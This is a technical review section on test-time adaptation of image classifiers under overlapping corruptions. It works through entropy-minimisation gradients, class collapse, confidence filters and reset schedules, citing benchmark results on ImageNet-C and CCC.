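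## Checking whether predictions can serve as training signals

Tent, SAR and DeYO all use the model's own predictions as a guide to the right answer. On single corruptions, those predictions are often good enough. Wang and colleagues averaged a ResNet-26's error over the 15 corruption types of CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. Recomputing the normalisation statistics reduced the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and entropy minimisation reduced it further, to 14.3%. Pseudo-labels gave 15.7%. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, entropy minimisation reduced the error from 42.6% to 37.3%.

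A model will probably get fewer predictions right when an image has both fog and blur than when it has only one. Before training the model on its predictions, it helps to know which of them would change its parameters and how many are wrong.

### How hard each prediction pulls

Take a classifier with two classes, heron and gull, and a single score z. The probability of heron is p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), so a positive score means heron. The entropy is

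H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Its derivative with respect to p is ln((1 − p) / p), which equals −z. The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p).

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so it adds a positive multiple of z p(1 − p) to the score. This term has the same sign as z, so positive scores rise and negative scores fall. The update therefore favors the predicted class more strongly, whether or not it is correct.

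The table compares this pull with those of two other training targets. Positive numbers strengthen the current prediction.

| Score z | Probability of leading class | Pull from entropy | Pull from a pseudo-label | Pull from the true label, if the prediction is wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | +0.118 | +0.378 | −0.622 |
| 2 | 0.881 | +0.210 | +0.119 | −0.881 |
| 5 | 0.993 | +0.033 | +0.007 | −0.993 |

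The entropy gradient is largest at a score of about 1.54, or a probability of 0.82, so entropy minimisation adjusts fairly confident predictions most and near-certain ones little. The pseudo-label gradient is largest for predictions near 0.5, which is one reason to combine pseudo-labels with a confidence threshold. Both methods barely change a near-certain mistake, whereas the true label would produce a large gradient in the opposite direction.

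With more than two classes, gradient descent on the entropy H changes the score of class k in proportion to p_k (ln p_k + H), where p_k is the predicted probability of that class. The score rises only if p_k is above e^−H, which is 0.435 for the heron photograph that the phone's model took for a gull. Gull, at 0.665, is above this cut-off, and its relative change is +0.283. The relative changes for heron and crow are −0.141 and −0.142, so the update lowers the score of the correct class about as much as that of an implausible one.

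Wang and colleagues point out that entropy minimisation on a single prediction has a trivial solution, assigning all the probability to the leading class. They try to prevent this by optimising parameters shared across a whole batch. Sharing parameters makes it harder to minimise each image's entropy separately, but it leaves another trivial solution, because a model that assigns every image to the same class with complete confidence also has zero entropy.

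### Too many frogs

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the model calls 300 of them frogs. Only 100 frogs exist, so at least 200 of those pseudo-labels are wrong. Class concentration of this kind puts a floor under the number of errors, which we can find without checking a single image:

errors ≥ sum of (predicted count − true count) over the classes with too many predictions.

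It is only a floor. A model that swapped all the frogs with all the birds would have perfect counts and 200 errors.

Danilowski and colleagues noticed that an unadapted ResNet-26 predicted "frog" too often on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise at severity 5. This bias also distorted one of their results. When they adapted models to images from three randomly chosen classes, accuracy on those images jumped unexpectedly. Frog was, by chance, one of the three classes in four of the five runs, and a model that predicts "frog" too often labels most real frogs correctly. For example, if a model labels 300 images as frogs, including 90 of the 100 real frogs, its accuracy on frogs is 90%, but 70% of its frog pseudo-labels are wrong.

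Corruption can also make images look alike to the model, which makes it more likely to put many of them in the same class. In *Uniformity First*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) studied this in CLIP, which represents each image by an embedding, a vector scaled to a fixed length. They measured how close the embeddings were by averaging exp(−d²) over pairs of images, where d is the distance between two embeddings. The average was 0.513 on clean ImageNet images and 0.855 under Gaussian noise at severity 5. If all pairs were equally similar, the cosine similarities would be about 0.67 and 0.92.

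In this setting, entropy minimisation reduced CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 23.09% to 0.22%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. Adachi and colleagues attribute the collapse to high confidence in wrong classes. But the result also depends on which parameters the method updates. They trained small matrices added to CLIP's attention layers, whereas Huang and colleagues tested Tent, which updated CLIP's normalisation layers and gained 1.4 points on the same benchmark. The learning rates and starting models may have differed too, so the collapse is better treated as a risk of entropy minimisation than as an inevitable result.

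### When clusters merge

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation for class concentration in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*. A trained network's features form a cluster for each class, and the final classifier draws boundaries between the clusters. When the images change, the clusters move but the boundaries do not. Some clusters drift across a boundary and partly merge with the cluster on the other side. Entropy minimisation then tightens the merged cluster, because nearby images receive similar gradients, and pulls more images across the boundary.

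They compared how often models predicted a class before and after entropy minimisation. Two of the tests used microscope images of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals, and the other two used ImageNet-C. All figures are percentages of images:

| Test | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
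| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

Under fog, at least 99% of the geyser pseudo-labels were wrong even before adaptation. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog resembles the steam around a geyser, which seems reasonable.

The paper concludes that the initial skew is the root cause of collapse and that entropy minimisation amplifies it. In the first row of its table, however, entropy minimisation removed most of the skew. A small calculation shows how entropy minimisation can either amplify or reduce the skew.

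In the two-class model, herons score +2 and gulls score −2, and there are equal numbers of each. Adaptation is assumed to change only an offset shared by all images. If a corruption adds 1 to every score, the scores become +3 and −1. The heron scores then push the offset up with a force of 3 × 0.045 = 0.136, and the gull scores push it down with a force of 1 × 0.197 = 0.197, so the skew shrinks. If the corruption adds 1.8 instead, the scores become +3.8 and −0.2. The upward force is then 0.081 and the downward force only 0.050, so the skew grows. The change from shrinking to growing happens at a shift of about 1.6, when every bird is still on the correct side of the boundary.

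Whether entropy minimisation corrects a skew also depends on how confident the predictions are. Suppose a second corruption halves the original scores to +1 and −1. Even a shift of 0.1 then gives +1.1 and −0.9, with pulls of 0.206 and 0.185, so the skew grows. In this toy model, entropy minimisation corrects a small skew only when the typical prediction has a probability above 0.82; below that, it amplifies any skew.

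This suggests how fog and blur could together cause collapse when neither does alone. Fog might skew the scores by an amount the model can correct, and blur might then weaken the scores enough for the same skew to grow. This is still a hypothesis to test, since a real network has thousands of scales and offsets, and raising the scales could separate the two groups before the offset grows out of control.

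### What a confidence filter lets through

The obvious way to guard against training on wrong predictions is to learn only from confident ones. Guha Majumdar and Saha's version of EATA uses only predictions with entropy below 0.4 ln K, where K is the number of classes. For 10 classes, the limit is 0.921, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.805 for the leading class if the other nine share the rest evenly.

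The entropy limit is less strict than it sounds because the remaining probability is rarely spread evenly over the other nine classes. A prediction of 50% frog and 50% bird has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693, and passes. An even split among three classes has an entropy of 1.099 and fails. In general, if a dataset has K classes, an even split passes when it covers no more than K^0.4 of them, which is 2.5 for CIFAR-10 and 15.8 for ImageNet. The limit therefore removes predictions spread over many classes but can keep those split evenly between a few.

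A filter can go wrong on overlapping corruptions in two opposite ways, as these invented results for 1,000 images show:

| Images | Pass the filter | Correct among those | Wrong labels used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fog | 700 | 90% | 70 |
| Fog and blur, case A | 60 | 85% | 9 |
| Fog and blur, case B | 650 | 50% | 325 |

In case A, too few images pass. A batch of 64 contains about four usable ones, so the model learns slowly and will improve about as much as it would from recomputing the normalisation statistics alone. The 60 images that pass may also come mostly from one or two easy classes, in which case the filter itself skews the training data toward those classes.

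The filter's entropy limit for 1,000 classes is 2.76. Adachi and colleagues report that CLIP's average entropy is 0.75 on clean ImageNet images, but 3.25 on ImageNet-C images with altered contrast and between 3.67 and 3.77 on the three noise types. They did not apply this filter, and we can't tell from an average what share of images exceeds the limit. Still, if one severe corruption can raise the average that much, a pair that includes it could easily leave little to learn from.

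In case B, many images pass, but half are wrong. Suppose the model gives frog a probability of 0.95 on all 300 of its "frogs", with the rest spread evenly. The entropy of each prediction is 0.31, far below the limit, so at least 200 wrong labels pass. Lowering the limit to 0.5 would exclude uncertain predictions but keep all these mistakes.

Nielen and colleagues point out that a filter's limit also has to suit the model and the dataset, and discarding images is wasteful when there are few of them. A limit chosen on single corruptions could suit pairs of corruptions poorly or discard too many images.

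### Choosing images by more than entropy

DeYO checks predictions on cut-up images to catch confident errors. If the probability of heron falls from 0.90 to 0.40 after the image is cut up, the prediction depended on shape, and DeYO treats it as more reliable. If the probability of frog only falls from 0.95 to 0.93, the model was probably responding to texture or noise, and DeYO gives the image little or no weight. This should catch many of the noisy images misclassified as frogs. However, images with heavy fog and blur may have little shape left to destroy, so DeYO could reject correct predictions too.

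SAR tries to limit the damage from wrong labels that pass the check. It first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the entropy most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original position. This steers the model towards regions where the entropy is flat. Flatness does not protect against errors that agree with each other, since a model that predicts frog for every image can be in a very flat region. SAR relies on its reset for that case.

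COME changes the loss instead, basing it on a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about the class probabilities themselves. If two images both have a 70% probability of gull but one has weaker evidence behind it, COME gives that image less weight. This should help when overlapping corruptions leave the evidence weak, but less when noise produces strong evidence for the wrong class.

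Nielen and colleagues' own method, DSBR, keeps every image and changes its weight. It estimates how often the model predicts each class, then divides an image's entropy loss by the number of classes times the frequency of its predicted class. In the frog example, each of the 300 images predicted as "frog" gets a weight of 1 / (10 × 0.3), or 0.33. If the other nine classes have about 78 predictions each, their images get a weight of 1.29. Every predicted class then has a total weight of 100, so the "frog" predictions can't dominate the loss. With 1,000 classes, a batch of 64 misses most of them, so DSBR keeps a running average of the frequencies over many batches.

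Nielen and colleagues compared four of these methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5. In the separate tests, each run had one corruption type, and in the mixed tests all 15 types appeared together. The accuracies are in per cent, and DSBR's come from the slower of two running averages:

| Method | ResNet-50, separate | ResNet-50, mixed | ViT-B/16, separate | ViT-B/16, mixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
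| Unadapted | 31.4 | 31.4 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Tent | 32.2 | 32.1 | 51.9 | 33.1 |
| SAR | 36.7 | 38.5 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| DeYO | 44.1 | 39.4 | 61.8 | 53.6 |
| DSBR | 49.7 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 60.9 |

The ResNet-50 here uses group normalisation, so no method could gain by recomputing batch statistics. The large differences between methods come from how they use predictions. DSBR's results suggest that class concentration causes much of the damage, because balancing the classes is almost all it adds to Tent. They don't show that merging clusters are the only cause of the concentration. The visual evidence for merging comes from two-dimensional maps of the features, which can distort distances.

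Averages can hide this sort of collapse. On the hospital images, Tent raised a ResNet's average accuracy from 87.4% to 87.9%, but on a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing between two classes. A test of overlapping corruptions could miss the same problem if it reports only the mean over all pairs of corruptions.

### Equal entropy, different accuracy

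Even a well-filtered objective may not determine the result. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran DeYO five times on ImageNet-C images with zoom blur at severity 5. They adapted to one image at a time and changed only the random seed:

| Seed | Final entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.247 | 45.1 |
| 1 | 0.241 | 34.6 |
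| 2 | 0.245 | 41.8 |
| 3 | 0.249 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 0.244 | 37.5 |

The entropies are almost identical, but the accuracies differ by up to 12 points. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, so entropy would have been a poor way to choose between runs. Adapting to single images is unusually unstable, and results may vary less with larger batches. But a researcher who compares one run on fog with one run on fog and blur could mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of overlap.

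Shamsi and colleagues respond by adapting several copies of the normalisation parameters at once and combining their predictions. The rest of the network is common to all copies. Each copy minimises entropy with its own optimiser settings, while an extra term keeps the copies from becoming alike. One version of the term rewards different predictions, and another is meant to penalise copies whose losses respond to the same changes in the image. (The printed formula for the second has a minus sign that would reward similar responses, presumably a misprint.)

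The reported gains over the best existing methods are 3–4% on mixed streams, 2–3% with single images and 1–2.5% when the class proportions change. Much of this may come from having several copies of the model. With single images and a vision transformer, an ensemble without the extra term beat DeYO by 2.23% on average.

An ensemble averages out differences between runs, but every copy starts from the same trained model. If that model already misclassifies many images as frogs, so that a third of its predictions are frogs, all the copies start with that error, and averaging them won't necessarily remove it. Shamsi and colleagues tested single corruptions and mixed streams, so it is still unclear whether disagreement between the copies would be useful on images with both fog and blur.

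### SHOT's demand for variety

SHOT opposes class concentration in its objective. With p_i for the predicted probabilities on image i, and p̄ for their average over the images, its loss is

average of H(p_i) − H(p̄) + β × pseudo-label loss.

The first term makes each prediction confident, as in Tent. The second favours varied predictions, because H(p̄) is high when the predictions as a group cover the classes evenly. For the third, SHOT computes a centre for each class from the features of the test images, weighting each image by its predicted probability for that class. It then labels every image with the nearest centre. The constant β sets how much these labels count in the loss.

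If a model confidently calls everything a frog, the first two terms are both zero. If it makes confident predictions spread evenly over ten classes, the two terms add up to −ln 10, or −2.30. If 30% of its confident predictions are frogs and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes, the sum is −2.15. So the loss falls as the excess of frog predictions disappears.

We can also work out which images change sides. Moving a little probability from frog to heron on one image lowers the sum of the first two terms exactly when

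p(frog) / p(heron) < p̄(frog) / p̄(heron).

In the frog example, the right-hand side is 0.300 / 0.078, or about 3.9. An image predicted as 60% frog and 30% heron has a ratio of 2, so SHOT pushes it towards heron, whereas Tent would push it towards frog. An image predicted as 90% frog and 5% heron has a ratio of 18, so SHOT pushes it further towards frog. The variety term can therefore correct a wrong prediction when the model is uncertain, but not when it is confident.

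It also assumes that the classes are about equally common. Suppose the phone's owner takes 1,000 photographs in the wetland one day, 800 of herons, 100 of gulls and 100 of crows. If the model labelled every photograph correctly and with full confidence, the first two terms would sum to −0.64. A model that spread its confident predictions evenly over the three birds would score −1.10, which is better, but it would have to mislabel at least 467 herons.

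Results for DSBR suggest that this matters in practice, since DSBR also pushes predictions towards balance. When Nielen and colleagues ordered the images so that one class dominated each batch, DSBR's accuracy with the vision transformer fell from 64.9% to 56.2%. With a faster running average, it fell from 64.4% to 42.2%. DeYO, which has no balancing term, stayed at about 62%.

Danilowski and colleagues' results for SHOT are more reassuring. They adapted it to noisy CIFAR-10 images from only two of the ten classes, and its accuracy on all ten rose from the unadapted model's 26.89% to 57.44%. Accuracy was 2.2 times the unadapted model's on the eight missing classes, but only 1.3 times on the two used for adaptation. They credit SHOT's clustering step, which may also improve how features are arranged for classes missing from the adaptation images. The gain may be smaller on the two classes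 because the variety term spreads predictions for their images over the other eight, but Danilowski and colleagues didn't test this.

SHOT's lead on overlapping corruptions may have the same explanation. The unadapted model predicts too many frogs under noise alone, overlap could make the excess worse, and SHOT is the only one of Danilowski and colleagues' five methods whose loss explicitly rewards variety. They didn't run SHOT without its variety term on these images, though, and SHOT also differs from Tent in its pseudo-labels and in how much of the network it retrains. A small experiment that removes one term at a time on their five triples could settle the question. It should also include mixed streams, where SHOT did worse than the unadapted model. Danilowski and colleagues attribute that result to SHOT's clustering, which assigns wrong labels because images with different corruptions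 mix together in feature space.

Variety is not enough by itself. When Adachi and colleagues used only the first two terms on CLIP, accuracy was 0.94%, little better than the 0.22% for entropy alone. They explain that a model can satisfy both terms by matching each image in a batch to some class description, regardless of what the image shows. With 64 images and 1,000 classes, many wrong matches satisfy both terms.

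With a teacher added, the same two terms reached 26.84%. The teacher is a slowly changing average of the adapted model, and its predictions serve as soft pseudo-labels. Entropy plus the teacher, without the variety term, reached 25.54%, so the teacher prevented most of the damage and variety contributed another 1.3 points. Adachi and colleagues' full method, UnInfo, also pushes the image embeddings apart, most strongly when the predictions are uncertain or all alike. It reached 27.10%.

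### Four checks on a pair of corruptions

Each of these problems leaves traces that a tester can measure before adapting the model and again afterwards:

| Check | Needs labels? | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the pseudo-labels that pass the filter | Yes | Much lower on the pair than on either corruption alone |
| Calibration error | Yes | Confidence well above accuracy |
| Share of images that pass the filter | No | Close to zero |
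| Predicted class counts | No, but needs rough class proportions | One class far above its expected share |

Calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. The usual method sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of images in each bin. Suppose 300 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 95% but only 40% are right, while the other 700 have a confidence of 60% and 60% are right. The calibration error is 0.3 × 55 = 16.5 points. All of this error comes from the 300 high-confidence predictions, which a confidence filter would keep. The error among the images that pass the filter, 55 points here, is therefore more useful than the overall error.

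The checks are most informative together because a high pass rate helps adaptation only if the pseudo-labels are accurate, and otherwise harms it. For methods without a filter, such as Tent, it makes sense to weight each image by how much it moves the parameters, since a wrong prediction at 88% confidence moves them about six times as much as one at 99.3%.

If fog and blur together give a low pass rate but accurate pseudo-labels, a looser filter or more images might help. If the passing labels are mostly wrong, a looser filter will make things worse, and recomputing only the normalisation statistics may be safer. If the problem is an excess of one class, a balancing method is worth trying.

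The evidence in this section for class concentration and confident errors comes from images with one corruption, mixed streams and hospital scans. Danilowski and colleagues report only accuracy for overlapping corruptions, so their results don't show whether the predictions were too uncertain to use or confidently wrong.

On a phone, only the two label-free checks can run automatically, and the class counts are hard to interpret. If 60% of the predictions are heron, the model may be skewed toward that class, or the owner may be in the wetland. If the share rises to 80% after adaptation, the model could be collapsing onto one class or correcting earlier mistakes. Asking the owner to name the bird in 50 of the "heron" photographs would usually show which is happening, because the standard error of the measured accuracy would be at most 7 percentage points.

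## Adapting over a long stream

The phone's owner can use fifty labelled photographs to check how well the model is doing that week. If the model keeps adapting, each update changes the predictions that the next update learns from, so a small skew in those predictions can grow with use. Overlapping corruptions could speed this up by causing more errors at the start, but the main long benchmark doesn't separate their effect from the effect of the stream's length.

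### How one error feeds the next

If a corruption raises every score in the two-class model by 1.8, herons score +3.8 and gulls −0.2. Every prediction is still correct, but entropy minimisation pushes the shared offset up with a net force of about 0.03.

Suppose the offset has risen by 0.3 after some updates. Herons now score +4.1 and gulls +0.1, so the model classifies every gull as a heron, and the gulls now push the offset up too. The net push is 0.066 + 0.025, or about 0.09, three times what it was. It grew because the model changed its own training targets, not because the photographs got harder.

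*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) splits each update into the step that the true labels would have produced and an error caused by wrong targets. A common safeguard against this error is to take the targets from an averaging teacher like UnInfo's. After each update, the teacher's weights become β times their old values plus (1 − β) times the adapted model's weights. With the usual β of 0.999, the original weights make up 0.999ⁿ of the teacher after n updates, which is 37% after 1,000 updates and 0.7% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past adapted models, so it also contains the errors they picked up from wrong targets.

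To see whether this matters, they trained a model to match its teacher's predictions, with no other safeguard, on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C and on CCC, the long stream of corruption pairs. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Teacher | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (unadapted model) | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Moving average | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
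| Frozen original model | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |

The averaging teacher helps on one pass but collapses on longer streams, whereas the frozen teacher keeps working. Slower averaging only delays the collapse. With β at 0.9999, CoTTA, which uses an averaging teacher, beat its frozen-teacher version over 20 passes but fell far below it over 100, so a 20-pass test would have favored the wrong version for long streams.

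### A toy model of collapse

Press and colleagues give a simple example of how entropy minimisation can first help and then harm. Their data are two clouds of points in a plane, one per class. A corruption rotates the clouds slightly and adds noise, mostly at right angles to the line between the classes. The network is a two-channel batch-normalisation layer followed by logistic regression, and Tent changes only the channel scales, γ₁ and γ₂.

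The arithmetic is easier without the rotation and the spread within each class. Let s be +1 for a heron and −1 for a gull, let n be the noise, and let the channels be s + n and s − n. The trained classifier adds them, which cancels the noise and leaves 2s. If adaptation turned γ₂ from 1 to −1, the classifier would subtract them, leaving 2n and reducing accuracy to 50%. The table compares the average entropy of these two solutions after normalisation. The weights are the same throughout, chosen so that adding the channels gives scores of ±2 in the last row.

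| Variance of the noise | Entropy when adding (100% correct) | Entropy when subtracting (50% correct) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The correct solution has lower entropy than the useless one when there is little noise, but higher entropy when there is a lot, because large random scores count as confident predictions.

Press and colleagues ran Tent for 60,000 steps with noise variances of 4 and 25. With a variance of 4, accuracy rose and stayed high. With a variance of 25, accuracy rose at first, but the scales kept moving past the good solution towards one with low entropy and low accuracy. This drift starts because the data is slightly rotated, which breaks the symmetry between signal and noise.

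This is another way two corruptions can cause collapse together when neither would alone. In the simplified version, noise of variance 5 leaves the correct solution ahead, but two independent noises of that size have a combined variance of 10, which puts the useless solution ahead. A single noise of variance 10 would do the same, so the outcome here depends on the total amount of noise rather than the number of corruptions.

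The toy model also predicts that the scales grow as entropy falls. Press and colleagues found this growth in every layer of a ResNet-50 on CCC-Medium, but it became visible only after accuracy had collapsed. Monitoring the size of the weights would not have given a useful warning.

### Runs of 7.5 million images

Earlier tests of continual adaptation mostly used concatenated ImageNet-C, which runs through the 15 single corruptions at severity 5, one after another, for 750,000 images. A CCC run is ten times as long, or about 117,000 batches of 64. Press and colleagues averaged nine runs at each of CCC's three difficulties and ten corruption orders on concatenated ImageNet-C. These are their accuracies, in per cent, with a ResNet-50:

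| Method | Concatenated ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Normalisation alone | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA is EATA without the penalty on changes to important parameters. ETA looks like the better of the two on concatenated ImageNet-C, but on CCC-Medium its accuracy ends up close to chance, while EATA reaches twice the unadapted model's accuracy. The penalty slows learning a little and, for this network, prevents collapse.

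EATA's penalty did not protect a vision transformer. EATA raised the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 from 40.1% to 44.4% on concatenated ImageNet-C, but lowered it from 42.0% to 38.5% on CCC-Medium and from 22.0% to 8.6% on CCC-Hard. Strengthening the penalty reduced accuracy on CCC-Medium further, to 27.8% at one and a half times the default strength and 16.5% at twice the default.

Adaptation does not always collapse over a long stream. Press and colleagues report that Tent was still above the collapse threshold after 100 million images of CIFAR-10-C. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no lasting decline in Tent, normalisation alone or their version of EATA over 256 batches of that dataset. A test of overlapping corruptions on CIFAR images, such as BoTTA's, could therefore miss a collapse that would occur on a dataset with 1,000 classes.

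### Starting over every 1,000 steps

RDumb adapts with ETA and restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates. Each reset erases the errors that have built up since the last one, along with anything useful the model has learned in that time.

Press and colleagues chose the reset interval on the four extra corruption types of ImageNet-C. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% at 1,000 and 46.4% at 2,000, so resetting too early hurts accuracy more than resetting somewhat late. ETA learns quickly enough to lose little accuracy from restarting. On these corruptions, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen.

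With the vision transformer, RDumb scored 50.2% on CCC-Medium, well above both EATA and the unadapted model. But resets do not always help. On CCC-Hard, a Swin transformer scored 9.3% unadapted and 8.0% with RDumb. This counts as a collapse, even though the resets kept errors from building up for more than 1,000 steps.

With batches of 64, a reset comes every 64,000 images. If the phone's owner takes 100 photographs a day, that is about once every 21 months.

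### What overlap contributes

The unadapted ResNet-50 scores about the same on concatenated ImageNet-C (18.0%) as on CCC-Medium (17.3%), but only CCC-Medium has two corruptions in most of its images. Press and colleagues don't use their results to isolate overlap, but the gains, in percentage points, are easy to compare:

| Method | Gain on single corruptions | Gain on CCC-Medium | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
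| Normalisation alone | +13.5 | +10.6 | 2.9 |
| EATA | +23.8 | +18.1 | 5.7 |
| RDumb | +28.5 | +21.6 | 6.9 |

CCC's length could explain EATA's difference but not normalisation's, because normalisation computes fresh statistics for every batch and carries nothing over. Its expected accuracy on an image therefore doesn't depend on where the image falls in the stream. RDumb carries its updates over for at most 1,000 steps, and both streams are many times longer than that. Something else about CCC-Medium must make its images harder to adapt to, and overlap is a plausible cause.

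The two streams also differ in that the single corruptions range from easy to very hard, whereas CCC-Medium stays near 17% accuracy. This probably doesn't explain why the single corruptions gained more. Normalisation gained 8.5 points on CCC-Easy, 10.6 on CCC-Medium and 5.3 on CCC-Hard, so if single corruptions follow a similar curve, a mixture of easy and very hard ones should gain less than a stream that stays near 17%. But gains also depend on the type of corruption, and the mix of types differs between the two streams.

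CCC's random crops could produce a difference in the observed direction. A crop that cuts off half the object lowers accuracy in a way that new means and variances can't repair, so adaptation recovers a smaller share of the lost accuracy. The ends of CCC's paths have the opposite effect because one corruption is absent there. They make up about two of every 34 points on CCC-Medium, and one corruption is very weak at the points near them. If overlap does reduce the gains from adaptation, these images make the reduction look smaller than it is.

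Another pair of streams gives the opposite result. On Press and colleagues' concatenated version of ImageNet-3DCC, with one corruption per image, the unadapted model scored 31.5% and normalisation added 4.2 points. On CCC-Easy, where the unadapted model scored a similar 34.1%, it added 8.5 points. Differences between corruption types can evidently outweigh any effect of overlap, so a gap of 2.9 points is weak evidence on its own.

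More recent results are consistent with the first comparison. Sójka and colleagues' frozen teacher gained 13.3 points over 20 passes of ImageNet-C and 10.4 on CCC. This makes a chance result less likely, but these streams differ in the same ways as the earlier pair, so the confounds remain.

Adaptation methods can collapse even when corruptions don't overlap. On concatenated ImageNet-C, Tent's accuracy is 15.6%, below the unadapted model's 18.0%. ETA's results are harder to interpret because it collapses on CCC-Medium but not on concatenated ImageNet-C, which is shorter and contains only single corruptions. ETA stays above the unadapted model on CCC-Easy, so a long stream of overlapping corruptions isn't enough to make it collapse.

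A low starting accuracy isn't enough either, at least on a shorter stream. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) repeated four harsh single corruptions 20 times, a total of 400,000 images. The unadapted model's accuracy was only 3.1%, yet ETA's accuracy rose from 30.6% in the first round to 35.8% in the last. This stream is about a twentieth as long as a CCC run, so we can't tell from it how accurate ETA would be after several million images with single corruptions.

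### Deciding when to reset

Several methods from 2026 are meant to improve on RDumb's fixed reset schedule. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when its predictions change unusually fast. One version tracks the running mean and standard deviation of the entropy and resets when the current value is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. With a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, an entropy above 2.5 or below 1.5 triggers a reset. Another version applies the same rule to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the current class probabilities are from a reference distribution. A reset either restores the original weights or, in the "soft" variants, moves the current weights part of the way back to them.

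On CCC-Medium, entropy detection with full resets averaged 44.2%, compared with 41.6% for RDumb. Divergence detection with full resets reached 43.8%, and both soft variants scored 41.7%. The lead of entropy detection with full resets over RDumb grew as the corruptions changed faster, from 0.5 points at the slowest speed to 1.5 at the middle speed and 5.7 at the fastest.

These results come from streams of one million images, less than a seventh of the standard length, so they provide little evidence about slow collapse. Mishra also compared thresholds on CCC-Medium itself, which may inflate the chosen threshold's results. Mishra attributes the gains to detecting abrupt changes of corruption, but CCC changes its corruptions in small steps, so it is unclear what the detector responds to. The reported gain is 2–3 points in the abstract, 3–5 in the conclusion and 2.6 in the table.

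Lim and colleagues watch for class concentration instead. Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), averages the class scores over a batch, converts the average to probabilities and computes C, the negative of their entropy. With 1,000 classes, C is −6.91 when the probabilities are even and 0 when one class has everything. The method resets when C rises above its own running average. It restores only the layers nearest the output, on the grounds that errors from wrong labels damage those first. For a ResNet-50, the share of layers restored is

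0.5 + 20 × (C − running average), up to a maximum of 1.

An excess of 0.01 therefore resets 70% of the layers, and an excess of 0.025 or more resets them all. After a reset, a penalty pulls important parameters back towards their average values from earlier adaptation.

Lim and colleagues added both kinds of reset to ETA and to ROID, a method that keeps blending the adapted weights with the original ones. The accuracies are in per cent:

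| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA, full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID, full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

The headline improvement of 44% on CCC-Hard is relative, from 15.4% to 22.2%. On the other two difficulty levels, ASR scores about 2 to 3 points higher than fixed resets. ETA's reported 19.0% on CCC-Medium is far above the 1.1% that Press and colleagues measured, so comparisons between papers need caution.

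Lim and colleagues also measured how full resets affect accuracy on CCC-Hard. About 40% of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy over the next ten batches, by 11.6 points on average, and the model took an average of 214 batches to recover. With ASR, about 38% of resets lowered accuracy, but the average drop was 2.5 points and recovery took 32 batches.

Most of the benefit of choosing which layers to reset comes from not resetting the early ones. With ROID, resetting every layer averaged 35.4% over the three difficulties, always resetting the last half averaged 37.9%, and resetting a variable share averaged 38.3%. The method takes 0.200 seconds per batch, up from 0.125. Lim and colleagues chose its settings on 5% of one CCC-Hard stream, which may partly explain its large gain there, although the same settings also worked on other datasets.

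Results for vision transformers conflict. Lim and colleagues report that ASR raised ROID's accuracy on CCC-Hard from 14.3% to 28.1% with a ViT-B/16. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a rerun in which ASR lowered accuracy from 24.0% to 16.0%. The rerun used only 50,000 images per stream, too few for accumulated errors to hurt ROID much, so resets had less room to help. The description of the rerun is also puzzling, because at the stated batch size of 64, a stream would end after 782 updates, before RDumb's first reset, yet the scores with and without RDumb differ.

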